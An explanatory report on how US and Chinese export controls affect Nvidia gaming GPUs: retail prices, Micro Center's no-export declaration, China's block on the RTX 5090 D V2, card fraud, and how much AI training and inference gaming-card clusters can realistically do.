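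Buyers of cheaper cards have mostly been paying for memory. In July, 8 GB cards sold for about their launch price in most countries, and in Australia the average card cost slightly less than at launch. The increases had spread by September, when Tom's Hardware found higher prices for the RTX 5080, RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5060. In October, Nvidia's cards cost up to 41% more in Japan than on Amazon in the United States, and the RTX 5060 Ti had risen the most, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU prices spike in Japan*.

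Nvidia can still sell all of these cheaper cards in China, so the controls give traders little reason to buy them abroad. The controls could raise the cards' prices indirectly if gamers who cannot afford an RTX 5090 buy an RTX 5080 instead. There was little sign of that in July, when the RTX 5080 was no further above its launch price than Nvidia's other 16 GB cards.

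## What else do ordinary buyers bear?

Price aside, Chinese gamers are the buyers most clearly worse off. The fastest cards they can legally buy are weaker than those sold elsewhere, and in May 2026 the Chinese government began blocking the best of them. In the United States, some RTX 5090 buyers have had to show photo ID and promise that the card will not leave the country. When Nvidia cuts a card's AI speed or memory to meet the rules, hobbyists and academics lose more than gamers do. Thieves have passed off RTX 5090s with no chip inside as working cards, though nobody has shown that export controls are the cause.

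There are few figures for how many people this affects. Most gamers are unaffected because they don't buy cards this powerful. In 2024, about 1% of the computers in a monthly survey by Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, had an RTX 4090.

### Photo ID at Micro Center

Around the start of October 2026, a Reddit user called Krothic described buying a desktop computer with an RTX 5090 at the Tustin, California, branch of Micro Center, an American computer shop chain. According to TechSpot, the manager said that Krothic had to fill in a form and have a driving licence scanned, and that the shop had started doing this two days earlier. Krothic posted a photograph of the form, and the press reported it widely, for example in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* (Morales, 2026).

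The form is called an "advanced computing product purchaser declaration". Jornal 24 Horas' *Loja nos EUA obriga cliente a assinar termo concordando em não exportar* (2026) lists what buyers have to provide:

- their full name, address, phone number and email address
- a government-issued photo ID
- the name of the person who will use the card, if it is someone else
- the place where they will install it, and what they will use it for.

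Buyers also sign a pledge that the card will stay in the United States. According to the headline of *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the form bans resale. TechSpot's description suggests that buyers promise only not to resell the card in a way that takes it out of the country. If so, they could still resell it within the United States.

The form follows federal guidance on preventing diversion but does not appear to be a federal requirement, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026). The guidance dates from May 2025 and recommends extra checks on sales of high-end chips, according to WinFuture's *US-Irrsinn* (2026). The pledge is stricter than the export rules because it covers every destination. A student who signs it and later moves to Berlin with the card would break a promise to the shop, even though exporters do not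 need a licence to send an RTX 5090 to Germany.

Micro Center had not responded to Tom's Hardware's questions about the form, so its reasons are unknown, but one is probably legal protection. A shop that knowingly sells a card to someone who plans to smuggle it can get into trouble itself, and a signed form is evidence that the shop asked.

The form would do little to stop smuggling. It has no space for the card's serial number, so customs officers who found an RTX 5090 in a crate bound for Hong Kong could not trace it to a buyer unless the shop had recorded the number elsewhere. TechSpot asks what happens if the buyer sells the card years later to someone who exports it, or if a burglar steals it. Gamers Nexus found a man in the United States who bought restricted cards from private sellers, so he would not have had to sign the form.

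WinFuture also points out that large smuggling operations use other methods. US prosecutors have accused three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. That sum would buy about 580,000 RTX 5090s at $4,299 each, far more than anyone could get from shops.

The form might deter people who buy a few cards for a smuggler, because they would have to hand over their ID and sign a false statement. In a criminal export case, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant broke the law wilfully, and someone who had signed the form would find it hard to claim they didn't know about the restriction.

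Some buyers like the policy, mainly because they hope it will stop scalpers, who buy scarce cards to resell at a profit. Others find it annoying or pointless, according to TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form*. In mid-September, a scalper could make about $2,100 per card, before fees, by buying RTX 5090s at Micro Center and reselling them online. The store still had them from $4,299, while sellers on Amazon and Newegg wanted at least $6,395 (黑白, 2026, *RTX5090全网断货 价格两周翻倍*).

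Two people on Reddit claimed that Micro Center would not sell an RTX 5090 to anyone who had ever bought one before. If that is true, the rule probably does more to stop scalpers than the pledge, but it would also turn away a small company or university lab that needs four cards for a server. Micro Center has limited sales before for reasons unrelated to exports. When the RTX 5090 launched, the retailer allowed one card per customer so that more people could get one, according to its answers to customers' questions, quoted in *Nvidia RTX 5090 and RTX 5080 buyers are already camping*.

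It is unclear how many people have had to sign. Micro Center has only about 30 shops, and the evidence is a few customers' accounts. One person reported filling in a longer form at a different retailer in the summer of 2025, so the practice may be older and more widespread than news coverage suggests.

Shops outside the United States have also tried to keep cards in their own countries. TechSpot reported that in 2025 a shop in Osaka announced on a sign in Chinese that it would not sell the RTX 5090 or RTX 5080 for use abroad. The United States does not restrict the RTX 5080, so the shop was probably trying to keep scarce cards for local customers rather than enforce American rules.

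### What Washington and Beijing each cost Chinese gamers

Until May 2026, every limit on which Nvidia gaming cards Chinese shops could sell came from the United States. The latest came from China.

| Date | Change | Who imposed it | Best new Nvidia card left for Chinese gamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | RTX 4090 needs a licence | Washington | RTX 4090 D, slightly slower |
| January 2025 | RTX 5090 launches above the limit | Washington | RTX 5090 D, nearly as fast in games |
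| April 2025 | new limit on memory bandwidth | Washington | RTX 5090 D V2 (from August), with less memory |
| May 2026 | customs blocks the RTX 5090 D V2 | Beijing | RTX 5080, clearly slower |

US limits have done fairly little harm to gaming performance. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times said most players would not notice a difference between the RTX 5090 and the V2 at 4K, the resolution of most new televisions. The columnist thought the V2 performed poorly in games at 8K, which has four times as many pixels, and with very large 3D images.

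Beijing's ban on the V2 hurts them more. Asia Times cites reports that the RTX 5090 is 30% to 68% faster than the RTX 5080. The V2 is close to the RTX 5090 in most games, so a gamer who has to settle for an RTX 5080 loses most of that extra speed. The V2 would not exist without the American rules, but they did not require China to block it.

Gamers who want the full RTX 5090 can turn to the black market. Peddie mentions a report of illegal sales at 91,999 yuan, or more than $13,000.

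### Did China really ban the card?

The Financial Times reported that Chinese customs added the V2 to a list of banned goods on 15 May 2026. It cited a document and two people who knew about the matter, according to Tom's Hardware. President Trump's delegation left Beijing the same day, after a visit that Jensen Huang had joined at the last minute. Graphics card makers in China confirmed receiving customs notices but did not know the reason, according to Peddie, and Nvidia had no warning.

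One Chinese card maker, Colorful, denied this in June, saying that the government had made no such decision and that it was still making and selling the V2, according to Mujtaba (2026), in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*. Colorful was then showing a new version of the card at a trade fair, so it had a reason to reassure customers. It may also have been using chips it imported before 15 May. The customs document and the other card makers' accounts are stronger evidence that China blocked imports, but Colorful's statement suggests that the card did not disappear from Chinese shops immediately.

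The Chinese government has not explained the ban, but observers have suggested several motives, including helping Chinese chip makers. In September 2025, regulators barred the country's largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, including one designed to comply with American rules, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). Blocking the V2 could extend that policy.

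The ban seems unlikely to do much for sales of Chinese gaming cards, though, because gamers can still buy the RTX 5080. Peddie expects those who wanted a V2 to do so. Asia Times describes the RTX 5080 as several times faster than the best Chinese card, but the same article mentions a new card from the Chinese company Lisuan that is supposedly as fast as Nvidia's RTX 4080. These claims can't both be right, since the RTX 5080 is only a little faster than the RTX 4080.

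The ban makes more sense if its target was AI developers. Chinese companies had been using the V2 in place of H200s they could not get, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*. A columnist for the Chinese site Kdnet called the card a "back channel" to Nvidia's newest technology. Blocking the card would push those companies towards Chinese AI chips. That target would also explain why customs blocked the V2 but not the RTX 5080, which has less memory and is less useful for AI.

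Nvidia's lock on the V2's AI speed slows the card but still leaves it almost as fast at AI arithmetic as the RTX 4090. This weakens the objection by card makers in China that, because of the lock, banning the V2 would not help Chinese AI chips.

Peddie also reports speculation that Beijing resented Nvidia selling China a deliberately weakened card at the price of a top model. Such resentment may have played a part, but it does not explain why China accepted the RTX 4090 D and the RTX 5090 D, which Nvidia had also weakened.

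If AI was the reason, Chinese gamers lost access to the V2 as a side effect of China's AI policy, much as they lost the RTX 4090 because of US AI policy. Nvidia does not publish sales of the V2, so the number of gamers affected is unknown.

### Hobbyists

Some people use gaming cards to run AI models at home. Asia Times lists Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and DeepSeek's models as popular choices in China. Nvidia slowed the V2's AI arithmetic and cut its memory to make the card acceptable to Washington, so these hobbyists notice changes that many gamers do not. The V2 does 29% less AI arithmetic per second than the RTX 5090.

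The loss of memory can matter more. One version of Gemma has 27 billion parameters, which take up 27 GB at 8 bits each. They fit in the RTX 5090's 32 GB but not in the V2's 24 GB. A hobbyist with a V2 can store the parameters in fewer bits, usually with some loss of quality, or keep some of them in the computer's main memory, which is much slower. The compromise is greater with an RTX 5080, which has 16 GB.

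Chinese hobbyists who need more memory can buy an RTX 4090 D converted to 48 GB, but it costs several thousand dollars, which is expensive for a hobby.

Hobbyists in other countries may soon have trouble finding cards too. Under the November 2026 rule, distributors may need a licence for RTX 5090s in Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, which together have about 600 million people. Only a tiny fraction of them would ever buy the card, but those who want one could find that local shops no longer stock it.

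### Academics and small firms

Academics in China and Hong Kong have kept using restricted cards, but they have to get them unofficially. They may have to pay a middleman and may be unable to get a faulty card replaced. Vinci Chow, whom Gamers Nexus interviewed in Hong Kong, and the Shanghai Maritime University tender are documented cases of academics using or seeking restricted GPUs. Two cases are too few to estimate how many researchers have gone without cards or changed their projects.

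Not all academics are bystanders, either. The Shanghai university has ties to the defence industry, and BIS would presumably want to keep cards from such a university even if the stated project is a civilian one, such as a container terminal.

Small firms are similarly hard to classify. A five-person company in Shenzhen that uses RTX 4090s to train a model for spotting faulty circuit boards is an AI developer, but not the kind BIS worries about most. It faces the same restriction as a company training a large language model but has fewer ways around it. Large companies can rent data centres abroad or negotiate for licensed H200s, while a small firm is more likely to depend on what a local trader has in stock.

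The rules also cover Chinese-owned firms abroad, so a supplier may need to notify BIS or get a licence before selling an RTX 5090 to a Chinese-owned animation studio in Berlin. A shop assistant would probably not know to ask who owns the studio, so the rule is likely to matter more for orders through a large distributor.

For most small firms and laboratories outside China, the problem is finding enough affordable cards. Nvidia's professional cards are an expensive alternative. The RTX Pro 5000 with 48 GB uses the same chip as the RTX 5090, but with a third fewer cores and slower memory, and costs $7,000 to $9,000, according to 黑白. Firms that need speed more than memory therefore keep competing with gamers for the RTX 5090.

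### Cards with no chip inside

In October 2026 a Reddit user reported buying a Gigabyte RTX 5090 from Amazon's second-hand store in the United Arab Emirates for 14,916 dirhams (about $4,100), roughly half the usual price. The buyer found loose connectors, removed the cooler and saw that the GPU was missing (青山, 2026, *天上只会掉陷阱！网友半价买RTX 5090翻车*). The buyer had asked Amazon for a refund but had not yet received a decision.

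According to 青山, the thief in such a fraud buys a new card, removes the GPU and memory chips, puts the cooler back on the empty board and returns it for a refund. If the warehouse staff check only the outside, the shop sells the card to someone else. The thief gets the most valuable parts for free, and the shop or the next buyer bears the loss.

The trade in converted cards could encourage this fraud. Workshops that rebuild gaming cards for servers need the same parts that are missing, and they leave behind empty boards and coolers that a fraudster can make look like a complete card. But the case in the Emirates rests on one buyer's account, and nobody has traced the missing parts. They could have gone to repairers, who also use them, and an RTX 5090's parts would be worth stealing even if nobody wanted to send its GPU to China.

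A different fraud affected more people. Micro Center confirmed more than 30 cases in which customers bought a Zotac RTX 5090 and found backpacks in the box, according to TweakTown's *This PC gamer purchased an RTX 5090 from Micro Center*. The evidence pointed to someone tampering with the boxes at Zotac's facility in China. There is no public evidence of where the cards went. A thief there could have supplied Chinese AI developers without having to smuggle the cards into the country, but could just as well have sold them to gamers.

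## How much AI can be trained and run on gaming cards?

A university group can train a small language model from scratch on about 100 gaming cards, and one server with a few cards can adapt or run much larger models that others have trained. Training a leading model takes far more cards. In theory, 25,000 RTX 4090s running for six months could do about as much calculation as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Nobody has reported a gaming-card cluster of that size, and the largest training run known in mid-2026 used 25 times as much calculation as GPT-4's.

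### Training, fine-tuning and running

To train a model from scratch, a developer starts with random parameters and adjusts them repeatedly as the model works through trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model further using much less text, for example to improve its answers about tax law. Running a model, or inference, means using the finished parameters to produce answers.

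Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two, but the number of tokens affects the total more. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes 1/150,000 as many, which a single RTX 4090 could do in less than a day.

Training also takes more memory. For each parameter, the usual method stores the parameter, the latest adjustment to it and running averages of earlier adjustments. Together these take 16 bytes, according to *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs 128 GB to train, but only 8 GB to run at 8 bits per parameter.

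### What limits a cluster of gaming cards

An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so even five of them could not hold those 128 GB. Training also produces intermediate results, which the GPU needs again to work out the next adjustments. For a model of this size, one text of 16,000 tokens can produce 68 GB of them. Developers can split the model among several cards, keep part of it in the computer's main memory, or discard the intermediate results and recalculate them later. But splitting the model or using main memory means moving more data over slow connections, and recalculating takes time.

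The speed of a card's memory usually matters less for training a model than for running one. During training, a GPU works on thousands of tokens at once, so it can use each parameter many times after reading it. When it runs a model for one person, it has to read the parameters again for each new token. For a model with 14 GB of parameters, memory speed limits an RTX 4090 to about 72 tokens a second and an H100 to about 240.

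The links between cards are a bigger problem for training. Cards that train a model together have to combine their adjustments at every step so that they all continue with the same parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, each card has 16 GB of adjustments to share, which takes half a second to send through an RTX 4090's slot and less than a twentieth of a second over an H100's NVLink. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which communication took up about 70% of the time when a common training method was run on gaming cards.

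Nvidia's driver makes this worse by stopping gaming cards from sending data directly to each other, so the data has to pass through main memory. The restriction is only in software, as Gupta, Walker and Reddie point out in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), and the startup Tiny Corp has released a modified driver that removes it for the RTX 4090.

A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing did the same with RTX 5090s. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the one-way speed between two cards rose from 31.5 to 56 GB/s, and that the delay fell from 14.3 to 0.4 microseconds. The group also removed a similar restriction on exchanges between servers, which more than doubled the speed at which 24 cards could combine their results. A skilled group needs some effort to get around Nvidia's restrictions, but can still build a cluster. However, a modified driver cannot make the slot itself faster.

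Nvidia also halves the speed of a gaming card's tensor cores when they add up results in 32-bit numbers, which developers commonly do in training to limit rounding errors. An RTX 5090 then does 419 trillion 8-bit operations per second instead of the 838 trillion used to calculate its TPP.

H100-equivalents therefore overstate what gaming cards can do in training, because they count 8-bit operations at full speed. An RTX 4090 is worth about a third of an H100 by that measure, but only a sixth at 16 bits, where *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) gives 165 trillion operations per second for the 4090 and 989 trillion for the H100. The 4,000 cards that one Chinese factory reportedly took apart in December 2023 would be worth about 670 H100s for 16-bit training, rather than 1,300.

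Gaming cards also use more electricity for the same work. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts and an H100 up to 700, but the RTX 4090 is so much slower that it uses nearly four times as much energy for each 16-bit operation. The RTX 5090, which draws 575 watts, is no more efficient.

Failures matter more in a large cluster, because one faulty card can stop all the others. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s in 2024. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 25,000 would stop about 12 times a day, and each time the developer would have to restart from the last saved copy of the model. There seem to be no comparable figures for gaming cards. Cards that a workshop has rebuilt for servers could well fail more often, since their chips have been resoldered.

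### Training a model on 25,000 RTX 4090s

A simple formula gives the length of a training run:

Training time = operations ÷ (number of cards × operations per second per card × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a card's theoretical speed that goes into useful calculation. A card loses much of the rest while waiting for data or for other cards.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model using 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about the scale of GPT-4, on 25,000 RTX 4090s. Each card can do 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 30% utilisation, the cluster does 25,000 × 165 trillion × 0.3 = 1.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The run would take 16.2 million seconds, or 187 days.

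OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 GPUs, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Those were reportedly A100s, which would finish the same work in 99 days at the same utilisation.

| Utilisation | Training time on 25,000 RTX 4090s |
|---|---|
| 10% | 561 days |
| 20% | 281 days |
| 30% | 187 days |
| 40% | 140 days |
| 50% | 112 days |

Small clusters do better than 30% of theoretical speed. The Puro-2B group reached about 73% on 24 RTX 5090s. When it expanded to 96 cards, the useful work per card fell by a fifth, to about 59%. Part of that loss came from dividing the same amount of work among more cards, which a larger model would help offset. But a cluster of 25,000 cards would be about 260 times larger. Meta reached about 40% with its largest Llama 3 model, using H100s with much faster links, so 30% would be a good result for RTX 4090s and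 20% may be more realistic.

The developer would also have to find 25,000 cards, which the Chinese factory would have needed more than six months to supply at its December 2023 rate. At 26,000 yuan each, the Chinese price in October 2023, they would have cost about $90 million. About 4,200 H100s have the same theoretical 16-bit speed and would cost about $105 million at $25,000 each, though they would have cost more on the black market. The H100s would need 3 megawatts of power instead of 11. A developer who could get either would have good reason to choose the H100s.

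The example looks small beside recent training runs. The largest known run, for the 2025 model Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. At 30% utilisation, 25,000 RTX 4090s would need almost 13 years to perform that many operations. Finishing in 187 days would take 625,000 cards, if utilisation did not fall further.

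Companies may have trained larger models since Grok 4. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run had kept to that trend for a year after Grok 4, it would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take 3.1 million RTX 4090s 187 days. This figure may be too high, because AI companies have put a lot of their compute into experiments to make training more efficient, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

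Large runs have also become more common. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with over 10²⁶ operations. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, each using at least five times as much compute as the example. At least one Chinese company, ByteDance, has already trained a model on the example's scale without needing gaming cards. Epoch estimates that its Doubao-pro took 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

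Better chips and training methods also arrive while a slow cluster is still training a model. Epoch AI has estimated the longest training run that makes sense given this progress. At 10% utilisation, the example run would take a year and a half, and the model could be out of date before it was finished.

However, developers can now train better models with the same amount of computation. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a better model than the original GPT-4. By DeepSeek's figures, V3 has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The 25,000 RTX 4090s could do that in a month at 30% utilisation, though they would probably achieve less because models like V3 need a lot of communication between GPUs. Even so, a gaming-card cluster that is far too slow to train a leading model could still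 train a useful one.

### What researchers have trained on gaming cards

In the most complete recent experiment, the Tsinghua group trained Puro-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens. The group used 24 RTX 5090s for the first 10 days and 96 for the next seven. The model's scores on tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge came close to those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024.

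The whole run took about 1.7 × 10²² operations, about 1/1,200 as many as the GPT-4-sized example. The group put the cost at less than $6,900, excluding data preparation, failed runs, networking and staff. This estimate assumes that a card costs $0.31 an hour, which the group calculated by spreading its hardware and electricity costs over five years. A buyer at autumn 2026 prices would pay more.

The paper is also direct evidence that restricted cards are used in China, since exporters need a licence or a NAC notice to ship an RTX 5090 there. The group appears to keep the cards in China, because it prices its servers in yuan and thanks a firm called Yanfu Investments for providing GPUs. It is unclear how the cards got there. The group also says that policy and cost prevent it from getting Nvidia's newest data-centre GPUs, so the controls may partly explain why it chose gaming cards. But it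 calculated that the RTX 5090 offered 2.7 times as much compute per dollar as a rented H200, which would make the card attractive anywhere.

Four cards can train larger models, but only slowly. Schultheis and Alistarh wrote software that trains models of up to 32 billion parameters on four RTX 4090s, with utilisation between 51% and 61%. The table shows the training speeds and how long training each model on 20 tokens per parameter would take. That ratio is an old rule of thumb for making good use of compute, but developers now often use many more tokens, such as the roughly 700 per parameter used for Puro-2B.

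| Parameters | Tokens per second on four RTX 4090s | Time for 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 71,000 | 5 days |
| 3 billion | 38,000 | 18 days |
| 7 billion | 16,500 | 98 days |
| 14 billion | 7,800 | 1.1 years |
| 32 billion | 3,400 | 6 years |

A model that fits on gaming cards may therefore still take too long to train. Schultheis and Alistarh also tried four L40S server cards, which use the same chip design as the RTX 4090. The server cards trained the largest model only about 24% faster, apparently because of heat or power limits.

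The slow speeds matter much less for fine-tuning, which uses far fewer tokens. RoundPipe, the software from the other Tsinghua group, keeps the model in main memory and sends each part to whichever card is free. On eight RTX 4090s, it fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters and reached at least 76% of the speed of existing software on eight A800 data-centre GPUs. The gaming server cost $2.32 an hour and the A800 server $8.16, so the gaming cards did at least 2.7 times as much work per dollar.

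RoundPipe also fine-tuned a model with 235 billion parameters on the same eight cards, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The server needed about 500 GB of main memory for this, and about 650 GB to fine-tune all the parameters of the 32-billion-parameter model. A server's main memory can make up for much of the cards' shortage of memory, as long as the software moves data while the cards are computing so that they don't have to wait for it.

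Two other projects deal with the memory problem in different ways:

- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Train Models on Cheap Clusters with Low Economic Cost*, trained models one block of parameters at a time. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the cost on RTX 4090s to about 2.6% of what the usual method cost on the same cards. On A100s and A800s it cut the cost to only 33%, so the usual method must suit RTX 4090s very badly.
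- *MegaTrain* (2026) describes a way to train on a single GPU with the help of main memory. Its tests include an RTX 3090, which the export rules do not restrict, in a computer with 251 GB of main memory.

When a model fits in a gaming card's memory, the card can outperform a server GPU. *Asuka-FM* (2026) compares training an image generator on an RTX 4090 and on an A40, an older server card with twice as much memory. The RTX 4090 was nearly twice as fast, at 51% utilisation. The model took up only 15 GB, so the A40's extra memory did not help.

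### Running finished models

Gaming cards are better suited to running models than to training them, because each parameter takes up less memory when a model is only being run, and separate copies of the model do not have to exchange data. A company can serve ten times as many people by adding servers, with no fast links between them.

Small models run well on a single card. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) tested models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on the RTX 5090 and two cheaper cards. Storing numbers at 4 bits instead of 16 made the models 1.6 times as fast and cut energy use by 41%, with a 2–4% loss in quality. The RTX 5090 produced text 3.5 to 4.6 times as fast as the cheaper RTX 5060 Ti, but when many users sent short requests, the cheaper cards produced more text per dollar. Export controls do not cover those cards, so a Chinese company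 could run chatbots on them without breaking American rules on gaming cards.

Knoop and Holtmann calculated that a business processing 30 million tokens a day would recover the cost of its cards in less than four months if it used them instead of paying for a cheap online service. They used a price of about $2,000 for the RTX 5090. At the September 2026 price of $5,000 or more, recovering the cost would take more than twice as long.

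Much larger models can run on gaming cards if main memory holds most of the parameters. Wang, Hou and colleagues ran the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on two RTX 5090s and a pair of server CPUs with 1.15 TB of main memory (*Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, 2026). This works because R1 is divided into many "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. The system produced 21.5 tokens a second, slightly above the 20 that Wang and colleagues treat as the standard for online services. It could also process a 45,000-token document in 30 seconds.

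The system also relied heavily on its CPUs and memory, so this is not quite the same as running R1 on two gaming cards. The memory has also become expensive. It would cost about $3,500 at the paper's price of $3 per gigabyte, but could now cost $14,000 if that price dates from before the 2026 shortage. The system is also designed for only a few users at a time. A company with millions of users needs GPUs that can hold a whole large model in fast memory and process many requests together. Operations per second are therefore a poor guide to how well a chip runs models, and a new index listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also accounts for memory and links between chips.

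Running models has become part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it according to how well it did. Producing the attempts is inference, so gaming cards could do some of it while data-centre GPUs make the adjustments. The model still has to fit on the gaming cards, which need regular copies of the updated parameters.

### The IAPS forecast to 2035

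IAPS simulated how many gaming cards a Chinese buyer could stockpile by 2035 and what that buyer could do with them. Its forecast appears to date from 2024, since it discusses the budget that BIS requested for 2025 and treats GPT-5 as a future model. It has three scenarios:

| Scenario | How the buyer gets cards | How likely IAPS thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept small enough not to provoke stricter controls | Likely, if controls on Chinese chip making largely succeed and policy on gaming cards stays much the same |
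| Massive investment | Very large legal imports, with broad access to the market | Implausible, so an upper limit |
| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, with the rest from illicit trade | No probability given |

The resulting supercomputer could have hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards. IAPS expected data-centre GPUs to be about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025, and about five times as fast in 2035. A million gaming cards would equal about 330,000 data-centre GPUs in 2025, but only about 200,000 in 2035.

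IAPS concluded that such a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4 and, within five years, train a model with as much compute as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. But it would not be enough to keep up with leading developers, and it would provide at most about a fifth as much compute as IAPS expected China to get from AI chips it made itself. IAPS thought that demand for gaming cards would depend on China's own chip production, smuggling and access to foreign data centres.

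The speed estimates came from published research and interviews with experts in distributed computing. IAPS judged that the problems with drivers and card sizes could be managed with enough engineering. The Puro-2B group's modified drivers and the blower cards from Chinese workshops support that judgement, though only for fairly small clusters.

### How the forecast compares with events so far

The forecast runs to 2035, so most of it can't be checked yet, but its assumption about legal imports already looks doubtful. In the baseline scenario, a Chinese buyer imports cards legally while trying not to alarm Washington. Since the forecast was made, the United States has limited the memory bandwidth of exported chips as well as their TPP, and in May 2026 Chinese customs began turning away the best card that Nvidia could still legally sell in China. None of the three scenarios includes China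 blocking imports.

There is also no sign of a stockpile on the scale that IAPS simulated. One reason may be that Chinese buyers have obtained so many smuggled data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 2 million RTX 4090s by the same 8-bit measure, or about 4 million for 16-bit training.

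Epoch's estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total. A million RTX 4090s would have added about a sixth to that. This is roughly in line with IAPS's "fifth or less", although IAPS compared its stockpile only with chips made in China. It is not always clear which chips belong in that category. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of the silicon chips in its Ascend AI processors from TSMC in Taiwan, in violation of export controls. Without them, Huawei would have made far fewer processors in 2024 and 2025.

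The speed gap may be growing faster than IAPS expected. IAPS forecast a fivefold difference in 2035, but at 16 bits an H200 already has 4.7 times the theoretical speed of an RTX 5090, and Nvidia's newer data-centre GPUs are faster still. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because IAPS was forecasting real training speed, which also depends on memory and software.

Gaming cards have also lost much of their price advantage, which IAPS put at three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. At its list price of $1,999, an RTX 5090 offers about 2.6 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as an H200 at $25,000. If the RTX 5090 costs $5,000, the two are about equal. At the $7,000 that American sellers were asking in October 2026, the H200 offers about a third more speed per dollar, even before counting electricity. The comparison might differ for a Chinese developer paying black-market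 prices for either chip, and RTX 5090 prices could fall again when the memory shortage ends.

The comparison with GPT-5 is harder to check because OpenAI has not published how much compute the model used. IAPS expected it to use much more than GPT-4. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it was smaller than Grok 4 but about as good, according to Transformer. The owner of a stockpile of gaming cards might therefore need less compute to match GPT-5 than IAPS assumed, if their training methods were as good as OpenAI's.

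## Has China's AI development been slowed despite the leaks?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese companies' AI development, though by months rather than years. Their developers complain of chip shortages, and their largest data centres are far smaller than America's. But they have gained a lot of compute by smuggling data-centre GPUs and renting others abroad, and in July 2026 one of them released a model that was only months behind the best American ones. Leaked gaming cards have made little difference. On paper, even 100,000 RTX 5090s would add only about 2% to the compute inside China.

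### What "slowed" means

The controls have slowed China's AI development if Chinese developers reach a given level of AI capability later than they would have without the controls. Nobody can observe how quickly they would have progressed if they could buy any chip they could afford. Neither the quality of the latest Chinese model nor its lag behind American ones is enough to show whether the controls caused a delay, though people often use these measures.

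If a company in Beijing releases a model in July that it would have released in March with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, the controls have slowed it by four months, however good the model is. Another company might release a model a year after its American equivalent because it started late and had little money. If more chips would not have helped, the controls have not slowed that company.

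The lag does give a rough upper limit on the delay caused by the controls. If a Chinese model is six months behind, and its developer would not have overtaken the Americans without the controls, then the controls can't have delayed it by much more than six months.

A shortage of compute is roughly equivalent to a delay. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, which means it doubles about every five months. A developer with half the compute it would otherwise have is therefore about five months behind, and one with a tenth is about 17 months behind. This assumes that training runs grow in proportion to a developer's total compute, and that the shortage does not lead developers to find better methods.

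The effects also take time to appear. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 A800s and H800s between the rules of October 2022 and October 2023, while the chips were still legal to buy. DeepSeek trained V3, its breakthrough model of December 2024, on H800s. A good Chinese model from 2024 is weak evidence against the controls, because its developer may have trained it on chips bought legally before the 2023 rules.

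### A ledger of China's compute

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added up the compute that Chinese companies had obtained from each source by about the end of 2025.

| Source | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
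| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's higher estimate for smuggling, 660,000, brings it to about two million.

The line for legal imports understates what those chips can do. About 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, because the H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. But the H20's memory is so large and fast that ChinaTalk considers the chip arguably better than an H100 for running models.

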